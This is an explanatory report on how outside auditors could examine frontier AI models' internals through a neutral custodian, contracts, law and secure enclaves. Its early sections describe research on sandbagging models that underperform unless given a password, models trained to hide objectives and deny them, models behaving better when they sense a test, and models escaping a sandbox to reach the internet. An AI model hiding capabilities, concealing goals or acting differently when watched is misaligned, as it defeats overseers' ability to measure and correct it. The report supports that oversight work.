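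Outputs are much less reliable evidence of *suppressed capabilities*, where a model performs worse in a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to find those two using transcripts, prompting and probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. The first team had trained its underperforming models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes flagged one of these models, but they also raised false alarms on honest models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

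Fine-tuning worked better, and training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of every underperforming model. But it also improved some honest models, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

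An auditor can test for *incompletely removed knowledge* in a similar way, by fine-tuning the model and checking whether the knowledge returns. Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further fine-tuning on a few examples brought such abilities back. The auditor's training examples must not contain the answers to the test, because the model could then learn the removed knowledge from them.

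The evidence on hidden objectives is mixed. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result can't show whether the weights mattered.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model. It identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0 percent when a second model helped it write many passages for the target model to continue. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but steering models toward honesty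 reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

This is good evidence that auditors should first try methods that need few resources. It is weaker evidence that internals are useless, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative results that the investigator failed to use.

### Awareness of being tested

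Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the strongest case for letting auditors see activations. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sometimes the model writes in its reasoning, which an auditor can read, that it suspects a test, but it may also recognize the test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines this second case as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to acknowledge it in words.

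Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of the internals of its model Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo also describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 in which removing thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. This is direct evidence that awareness changes behavior. However, the experimenters had to edit the model's reasoning text, which is shallower access than reading activations.

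OpenAI gives an example of what auditors can learn from a model's answers and reasoning text, without its activations. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score on a test might lead to retraining or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52 percent of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0 percent in a version without this setup. If the reasoning had contained no such signs, the auditors could not have told whether the model was unaware or just didn't say so.

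Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal and written signs in six open models to see how often they disagree. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. At each layer, the probe is the average difference between the two sets of activations, scaled to length one. Suppose activations were only two numbers long and averaged (3, 1) for the evaluator prompts and (1, 1) for the user prompts. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). A new prompt with activations (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5.

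The AUROC measures how well such scores separate two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies, and the correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's was below 0.19.

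On these figures, reading a model's replies is a poor substitute for a probe, if the probe really detects awareness. It may not, because the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the two sets also differed in subject and style. But Heidari and colleagues found that steering models toward the "evaluator" side made them say more often that they were being tested, which suggests that the probe captures something relevant.

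An auditor who needs activations may not need many of them. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. But even with full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on. Similarly, a probe trained on obvious tests could fail to detect that a model recognizes subtle ones.

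### Fixed requests and open-ended audits

A custodian could answer several of these questions with a few numbers. To measure a dangerous capability, it could run the auditor's tasks and return the success rate. To check for suppressed capabilities or removed knowledge, it could test the model, fine-tune a copy on the auditor's examples, test it again and return both scores. To check whether the model recognizes tests, it could apply a probe and report how well the probe's scores separate test prompts from ordinary ones. After a few requests of each kind, the custodian could write a standard protocol for it, as a hospital does for routine disclosures.

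The search for hidden objectives is different, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, the agent chose each message in light of earlier replies and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior only at the end. Much interpretability work is just as exploratory. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that this work required "full code access to the model in some complicated way".

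A request for such work can list only the permitted tools and layers, a query budget and an end date. The custodian would then have to review each request individually, as a hospital reviews an unusual disclosure. The developer could instead let evaluators work inside the company.

Open-ended work does not always require deep access. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* used no activations, although they needed to control the exact text the model was continuing, which ordinary chat products don't allow. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal to give auditors complete access to a mock model, where they could explore and develop tests before submitting them to run on the real one. This would help auditors refine their methods, but it couldn't reveal surprises that exist only in the real model.

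### An access request

Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion one-byte weights, stored in a 500-gigabyte file. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers per token. An auditor wants to know whether the model has an internal representation of being tested, and brings a probe and 20,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total.

The auditor can't bring a finished probe, because its numbers have to come from this model's own activations. The auditor therefore supplies a program that builds the probe, together with the short prompts it needs. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations it is trained on, so the custodian can run the program and keep the activations. The request might read as follows:

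| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model register internally that a prompt is a test? |
| Presumption | It does not. The auditor will reject this if the AUROC over the 20,000 prompts is 0.70 or more. |
| Prompts | 10,000 that look like tests and 10,000 that look like ordinary use, matched for subject, length and style |
| Probe | A program, 16 pairs of short prompts to build the probe at each layer, and 400 separate labeled prompts to choose the best layer |
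| Access | Activations at the last token of each prompt: from all layers while choosing, then from the chosen layer only |
| Results | One score per prompt, labeled with a query code, and the position of the chosen layer |
| Stays with the custodian | All activations and the finished probe |
| Not requested | Gradients, steering, fine-tuning, weights |

The auditor doesn't name a layer in advance because the best one varies between models. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, some layers did worse than guessing. The custodian can use the 400 extra prompts to choose a layer, without using the 20,000 that determine the result.

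The threshold of 0.70 is far higher than statistical significance would require. With 10,000 prompts of each kind, chance would typically move the AUROC by only about 0.004, so even 0.51 would probably be statistically significant. But a difference that small could come from a slight mismatch between the two kinds of prompts, so we would learn little about the model from it.

The auditor is requesting 20,000 numbers. The raw activations behind them would come to about 328 million numbers for the last token of each prompt, or about 164 billion for every token at that layer. The auditor could request only the AUROC, which is a single number, but individual scores make it possible to check for other explanations, such as a probe that responds to formal language. If the custodian considered 20,000 scores too many, the auditor could list these checks in advance and receive only their results.

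An AUROC below 0.70 would not prove that the model is unaware of being tested, because the model might represent a test in a way that this simple probe can't detect. A higher AUROC would not show whether awareness changes the model's behavior. To find out, the auditor would need to steer the model and compare its replies, and to justify that access in a second request.

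## Choosing a custodian and writing its agreement

The custodian has to receive the auditor's request for 20,000 scores, decide whether to approve it, run it and withhold everything else. In a hospital, one employee can do all of this, because coding records takes little more than a secure server and permission to read the charts. Running a frontier model takes much more expensive equipment, and the organization that owns it may not be the best one to decide what an auditor sees.

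### Six candidates

The ratings below are rough judgments about a typical organization of each kind. "Good" always means good for the audit, so a candidate with little exposure to government orders rates well on that point.

| Candidate | Independence from developer | Security skill | Exposure to government orders | Funding | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's separate team | Poor: same employer | Good: already guards the weights | Good: no new holder to target | Fair: the developer can cut it | Fair: the developer bears its own losses |
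| Cloud company | Fair: developers are its customers | Good | Fair: often receives orders for customers' data | Good: fees | Good: can pay large damages, though its contracts usually cap them |
| Nonprofit | Good, if developers don't fund it | Poor to fair | Fair | Poor: relies on grants | Poor: few assets |
| University | Fair to good: some take developers' grants | Fair | Fair: public ones also face records requests | Fair | Fair |
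| Government institute | Good | Fair to good | Poor: part of the government | Fair: budgets change with politics | Poor: often hard to sue |
| Jointly governed facility | Fair to good: depends on who votes | Good, with an experienced operator | Fair | Fair: shared fees | Fair: needs insurance or members' guarantees |

Using the developer's own team as custodian is closest to hospital practice, where honest brokers usually work for the hospital. The team would protect the weights well, but the auditor would have to trust the developer about which model the team ran.

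If a cloud company already stores the weights, appointing it as custodian creates no extra copy that could be stolen. However, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Illinois's new audit law forbids any financial interest between a developer and its auditor. If the same rule applied to custodians, these companies could not serve as custodians for the developers they have invested in.

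Containing a model is difficult even for specialists. OpenAI reports that the security company Irregular ran hacking exercises that should have had no connection to the internet, but a mistake in the test environment let the models reach it. A small nonprofit or a university department would probably find containment harder. A hospital broker has never had to guard against this kind of failure, because patient records can leak but can't take actions of their own.

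Since no candidate does well on everything, splitting the job seems better. A jointly governed body could decide what auditors may run, while a cloud company or the developer supplies the machines. The body would need staff who could check for themselves what the machines were running, and developers should hold fewer than half of its votes. Until such a body exists, a nonprofit that does no evaluations could make the decisions.

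Existing proposals don't provide for a custodian of this kind. Hurel and colleagues wrote their May 2026 report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts. For each of seven security risks, they make the developer responsible for technical controls, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for contractual ones. A custodian would have to take over some of the developer's responsibilities, such as running secure enclaves and limiting auditors to the tools their task requires.

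### Custodians that also evaluate models

Some plausible custodians, including the UK AI Security Institute, test models themselves. OHRP treats a broker who helps analyze the data as an investigator. By the same reasoning, a custodian that helps interpret an audit's results becomes an auditor with access to the weights, the situation the arrangement is meant to prevent.

The health rule applies to each study separately, so an institute that tests models could act as custodian for a university's audit if it took no part in that audit. But it would see the university's unpublished prompts, and it might be writing its own report on the same model. At a minimum, it would need separate staff for the two jobs, with no access to each other's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing firms and developers, and the institute could require the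 same of staff who switch between its two teams.

A custodian could also make research decisions by accident. In the audit of test awareness, it would do so if it chose between two tied layers or rewrote the auditor's program after a crash. The auditor should therefore write a rule for ties in advance. If the program crashes, the custodian should send back a plain error message and leave the repair to the auditor.

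### Paying the custodian

In other industries, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. A model custodian would struggle to meet that standard. If five developers paid equal fees and the custodian had no other income, each would supply 20 percent. The custodian would need seven equal-paying clients to keep each below 15 percent, and eleven to keep each below 10 percent. The paper accepts that the field may need a higher threshold because it has so few large developers.

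OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. This is a sensible minimum, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. A custodian could do so even more easily, by being slow to approve requests. Funding for a fixed period of several years would reduce the pressure, especially if an outside body collected the money from all developers and none of them could cancel early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists sustainable funding among the unsolved problems in outside assessment.

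### How much independence an audit needs

The right custodian depends partly on how much the auditor is willing to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates for whole audits.

| Level | Length | Access to models | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost |
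|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, filters the auditor can switch off | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Adds output scores, samples of logs and the ability to remove safeguards | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
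| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds inspection of training data, weights, deployment settings and hardware | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

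A developer's own team could act as custodian for an AAL-1 audit, because the auditor already relies on the developer's statements at that level. It could not at AAL-3, where the audit is supposed to catch most attempts at concealment. A fixed list of queries would also be too restrictive at AAL-3, because the auditor must be free to follow up on anything that looks wrong.

The audit of test awareness doesn't fit any level well. It uses activations, which the scheme reserves for long and expensive engagements, but a custodian might answer its one narrow question in a few weeks. A custodian could make short, narrow audits that use activations more common, since an auditor would no longer have to spend several years winning a developer's trust before learning anything from a model's internals.

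### The clauses

HIPAA requires a data use agreement for a limited data set but prescribes only a few terms, and hospitals often add more. The right-hand column lists proposed terms for an AI model custodian, with deadlines chosen for illustration.

| Clause | What HIPAA requires in a data use agreement | Custodian agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted queries | The permitted uses, and who may receive the data | The permitted programs, prompts, layers and results, with a limit on queries |
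| Approval | No deadline; the hospital decides | The custodian decides, within 2 working days for standard requests and 10 for others |
| Ban on release | The recipient may not identify or contact patients | Nobody gives the auditor the weights or decryption key, and the auditor may not try to rebuild the model |
| Logging | Nothing specific | The custodian logs every query; the developer sees totals and security alerts, but no prompts |
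| Retention | Nothing specific | The custodian deletes activations after each run and keeps what it needs to repeat the run |
| Publication | Nothing specific | The developer may remove listed kinds of secrets, but no findings |
| Appeals | None | An independent mediator rules within 5 working days |
| Breach notice | The recipient reports any use the agreement doesn't allow | Each party tells the others within 24 hours |
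| Dangerous findings | Nothing specific | The auditor tells the developer and custodian within 24 hours, and a named public body if the developer fails to act |
| Expiry | Nothing specific | All accounts close automatically on a fixed date |

*Queries and approval.* The custodian needs deadlines for reviewing requests because outside evaluators often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A ten-day review would have used up all of that time, so the auditor's time should start only when the custodian approves the request. If the custodian misses a deadline, the request should go to the mediator. Automatic approval would be dangerous because an auditor could flood the custodian with requests and get some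 approved without review.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, so steering and fine-tuning should get the longer review. They based their ratings mainly on expert judgment and published research, and expect to revise them as evidence from real evaluations accumulates. They also suggest banning distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs to train a copy.

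Auditors also need some freedom to change their plans. Suppose the scores suggest that the probe responds to formal language, and the auditor wants to run another 2,000 prompts to check. If the program, the layer and the type of result stay the same, the custodian could treat the new run as a standard request.

*Logging.* Hurel and colleagues want the developer to review patterns in an evaluator's queries, which could expose an attempt to copy the model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends preventing developers from watching the tests. A custodian can satisfy both by reading the logs itself and alerting the developer only to suspicious patterns. The custodian could also protect tests such as SecureBio's, which evaluate whether models could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and adds distinctive strings of text to its tests so that it can later check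 whether they have leaked.

*Retention.* The custodian should keep the prompts and the auditor's program for as long as anyone may dispute the findings, and the developer should agree to preserve the exact version of the weights used in the audit for the same period. Destroying everything at the end would protect the developer, but nobody could then check the result. The custodian can delete the 328 million activations from the chosen layer, because it can recompute them from the prompts, program and weights.

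*Publication.* Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 allow outside testers to publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work a tester produces using them. Under those terms, the AUROC from an audit of an unreleased model would be confidential, and OpenAI could block its publication.

SecureBio follows a rule that would suit a custodian agreement better. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavorable results. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Under this rule, the developer in the audit of test awareness could ask the auditor to leave out the position of the chosen layer, but not the AUROC.

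A hospital can refuse a researcher's request without offering an appeal. A developer that refuses an auditor may be hiding something, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes fast independent mediation and says auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Similarly, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence must say so in the published opinion.

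This makes it important to record who refused and why. If an independent custodian rejects a request because the results would reveal weights, the refusal is not evidence of a problem with the model. But readers of the audit should know if the custodian was willing and the developer objected.

*Dangerous findings.* An auditor might discover that a model can help someone build a weapon. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators report such capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and that contracts protect good-faith research from legal claims. But telling only the developer is not enough if the developer does nothing. The OpenAI excerpts allow disclosures that the law requires, but give no general permission to warn a government voluntarily. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* recommends confidentiality clauses with clear penalties, but cautions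 that they should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. Naming a public body that the auditor may warn would let the auditor report the danger without breaking the contract or publishing dangerous details.

### What gives the agreement force

HHS can fine a hospital that violates HIPAA, and a federal agency can withdraw funding from an institution that violates the Common Rule. A custodian agreement would instead be enforced mostly through contract law. If an auditor leaked the weights, the developer could sue, but few auditors or nonprofit custodians could pay what a frontier model is worth. This is a good reason to check security before granting access, as both the Frontier Model Forum and Hurel and colleagues recommend.

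A developer can also refuse to sign. Only legislation can give auditors a right to access, and so far it has done so in general terms.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues explain that this includes access to internal components and to versions of the model without safeguards where appropriate. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

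A custodian could make the second exemption harder to claim. An evaluator who never holds the weights doesn't need the skill to protect them, so more evaluators would qualify.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), "appropriate" access may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, though appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make AL2 the usual standard.

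Whether AL2 covers the audit of test awareness is debatable. Charnock and colleagues place full access to activations at AL3. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but place partial access to selected activations at AL2. An auditor who wants one number per prompt, computed from one layer, has a reasonable case for AL2. A developer could just as reasonably argue for AL3, because the program must read every layer to choose that one.

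#### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate.

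The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor would therefore have to argue that activations are necessary to check the developer's compliance. That argument would be strongest if the developer had publicly promised to measure whether its models recognize tests. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so an auditor who was refused materials could complain but could not sue under it.

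The Act also requires auditors to follow the developer's reasonable security protocols, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A developer could use this requirement to keep auditors away from a model's internals. It could also adopt a custodian agreement as its protocol, which would give the agreement some legal backing.

The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision explicitly giving any state body the right to see it.

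#### Voluntary standards

The RUSI taskforce's proposals would fill some of these gaps without new law. Hurel and colleagues recommend common definitions of access levels, shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access, and a system for sharing lessons from security incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for the most lenient auditor. It suggests an oversight board that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. Such a board could also certify custodians, and the threat of losing certification might deter a small nonprofit more than the threat of a lawsuit whose damages it couldn't pay.

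### Court orders and subpoenas

A court can override a promise of confidentiality. Under the contract excerpts from OpenAI, a recipient may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let the other party take part in the proceedings.

Health researchers have stronger protection. Under the Public Health Service Act, the National Institutes of Health and other federal health agencies issue Certificates of Confidentiality for research that collects sensitive information about identifiable people. With few exceptions, a researcher who holds a certificate must refuse to hand over that information in legal proceedings unless the participant consents.

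Model custodians seem to have no equivalent protection. A certificate might protect patients' records that an auditor used to test a medical model, but it would not protect the weights, because they are not information about a research participant. The custodian would have to rely on trade-secret law and ask the court for a protective order, which limits who may see the material.

The law on patient safety organizations, to which hospitals report errors, offers a closer precedent. Congress made these reports privileged because hospitals might otherwise stop reporting, so litigants usually can't obtain them. The privilege does not cover a patient's original chart. A similar law could protect a custodian's logs and an auditor's unpublished prompts while leaving the developer's own records open to the courts.

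Extending the privilege to an audit's findings would be harder to justify, because people harmed by a model might need those findings as evidence. Protecting the custodian's copy of the weights would disadvantage litigants much less, since a court could order the developer to run tests on the model instead. But a privilege against subpoenas might not stop a national security order or a demand from a foreign government. A custodian that could not decrypt the weights by itself would have much less to hand over.

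## Running an audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets a custodian run a model without being able to read its weights. A hospital's honest broker can't work this way, because someone has to read a patient's record to code it. People would still decide which program may run on the model, but the hardware could do the rest of the broker's job, which is to bring the secret material together and release only the agreed result.

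Hospitals have started to use secure enclaves themselves. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a service that tests medical AI models on patient data while hiding both the data and the models' code. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that makes AI benchmarks, created the testing platform, which now runs in enclaves on Google's cloud.

### How a run works

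Trask and colleagues describe how the hardware works in their technical report on the double-blind pilot. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, encrypts all the enclave's memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, so nobody can use them to watch or alter the program.

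Attestation combines the chip's signature with hashes. The hash of a file is a short string that changes completely if anyone changes even one character of the file, so it identifies exactly which program is running. The audit of test awareness could go as follows:

1. *The parties agree on the software.* The developer supplies the code that runs its model, and the auditor supplies the program that builds the probe. The custodian adds an output filter that lets through 20,000 scores and the position of one layer. They review the code and work out what its hash should be.
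2. *One party starts the enclave.* In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, this party can also shut the enclave down but has no other special powers.
3. *The chip attests to the software.* Each layer of software, from the firmware up, hashes the next layer before starting it. The chip signs these hashes, together with an encryption key that the enclave has just created and a random number from whoever asked for the report. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
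4. *Each side checks the report.* If any hash differs from the expected one, the developer and the auditor send nothing.
5. *Both sides upload their material.* The developer sends the 500 gigabytes of weights through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open, and the auditor sends the prompts in the same way.
6. *The program runs.* The enclave decrypts the weights and prompts in its protected memory, builds the probe, chooses a layer and computes the scores.
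7. *The results leave.* The filter checks that the output has the agreed size and format, and the enclave sends it to the auditor and shuts down.

An expected hash is useful only if people know which software it identifies. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program with the same hash. The auditor doesn't have to rebuild the program personally, because if many people do, a single honest one who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

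Developers may also want to keep some of their code secret. PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot, allows this by breaking programs down into simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. A party may hide part of its code if that part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side can also give the other a mock version of its model or test to practice on.

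The approved list protects the auditor's prompts better than it protects the weights, because the auditor's program is meant to send results out of the enclave, while the developer's hidden code has no legitimate way to send anything out. A dishonest auditor could write a program that uses only ordinary arithmetic to copy one weight into each of the 20,000 scores. The custodian should therefore insist on reading the whole probe program.

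### What each side still has to trust

| Who | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It leaks a chip's secrets or certifies a fake chip | Its closed firmware is the same for every customer, so it is hard to aim at one audit |
| Cloud operator | It works with the chip maker to get around the encryption | The two companies have little reason to risk their reputations together |
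| Reviewers of the code | They miss a flaw or a back door | Open source code, reproducible builds and several independent reviewers |
| Whoever checks the attestation | They approve a report they should have rejected | The developer and auditor can each check it themselves |

Code review is probably the hardest of these to get right. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) points out that attestation identifies the software in an enclave but doesn't show that the software is free of flaws and back doors. If the auditor's program contains code that extracts the weights, the chip will still sign the program's hash.

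Flaws can also come from outside the program. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed a system that WhatsApp uses to summarize messages in enclaves, where its parent company, Meta, isn't supposed to be able to read them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the firm writes that developers must include all critical data in the attested hashes and never trust data they left out. For example, if the limit of 20,000 scores were in a separate settings file, someone could raise it without changing the program's hash.

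Enclave hardware has weaknesses, and there are known attacks on it. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds significant protection. These weaknesses are a reason to combine an enclave with a trustworthy custodian, since an attacker would then have to get past both.

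### The double-blind pilot

The 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on just five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined, the nonprofit behind PySyft, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the rehearsal gave useful feedback on which security features were still missing.

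Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on August 27, 2026, in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Two organizations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. AVERI, a nonprofit that researches AI auditing, used prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

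The enclave combined an Intel processor with a single NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. In the MLCommons test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them, so Google could not see the replies either. The technical report gives no test scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about how safe the model is.

The procedure relied heavily on Google. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code that ran Gemini used proprietary Google operations that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of that code or restrict it to an approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from source, because building it requires private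 signing keys.

A dishonest Google would therefore have had several opportunities to read the prompts. But the pilot was also meant to prevent accidents, such as test prompts ending up in a later model's training data. An enclave is clearly better for that purpose than sending Google the prompts and relying on a promise not to log them. A custodian could strengthen the arrangement by renting machines from a company other than the developer and letting the auditor check the chip's signature directly.

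Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5 percent for the computing overhead of this hardware, and report that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. A custodian with standard contracts and previously reviewed programs could save much of the time these take. The H100 used in the pilot has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the invented model's 500-gigabyte file would need at least seven H100s with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their system to such clusters.

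### Getting activations out

The published accounts of the pilot describe prompts and responses. An audit of internals also needs software that can access those internals while the model runs.

Researchers can already study the internals of open models through a remote service. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project led by Northeastern University with government funding, keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines. A researcher uses its software library, NNsight, to write a short program that reads or changes activations at chosen points in the model. The service runs the program and returns the values the researcher asked to save, so the researcher doesn't need a copy of the model or the expensive hardware to run it.

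The auditor's probe program would fit this format well. The service runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it does not need to hide the weights or restrict what researchers take away. A custodian could copy its process for submitting programs but would have to add sealed hardware and a check on the results.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system with both. In an earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Alejandro Tlaie, who worked on the system, and Jimmy Farrell examined how outsiders could securely evaluate more than a model's answers. An auditor could capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input and see which of the model's specialized subnetworks handle each token. An egress control would restrict and monitor everything that leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*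 sets out a similar architecture and describes three ways to arrange the machines, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that more developers would take part.

The audit of test awareness needs only the first of these tools, so the custodian could leave steering and gradients out of the approved software. The attestation report would confirm that they were left out.

#### What the test on GLM-5.1 measured

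Pour Demain tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 chips. The available figures come from Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform hosted the test. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made the model 33 to 38 percent slower when a tool for reading activations was attached. In ordinary use, an enclave slows the model by only about 5 to 7 percent.

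Most of the difference comes from communication between the main processor (CPU) and the graphics chip (GPU). The CPU normally has to send the GPU hundreds of instructions for every token the model generates. To save time, standard software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. A replay would skip the small pieces of code that the tool, vllm-lens, runs on the CPU as each layer finishes, so the tool turns the recording off and the CPU has to send the instructions individually again. In an enclave, this traffic also has to be encrypted, which slows it down, while calculations within the GPU run at nearly full speed.

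The post's timings separate these effects:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These timings seem to come from a second model that the post doesn't name. For GLM-5.1, the post gives 6.7 percent with recording on and 33.4 percent with the tool attached, so the upper end of the 33-to-38 range probably doesn't apply to GLM-5.1.

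The percentages also leave out the largest slowdown. Turning off the recording made the model about three and a half times slower even without the enclave. The slowest set-up in the table takes 4.9 times as long as the fastest. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording every layer except the ones the auditor wants to read, which would recover some of that time. The audit of test awareness would probably slow down less anyway, because it doesn't generate replies. The model can read a 500-token prompt in one pass, but writing 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

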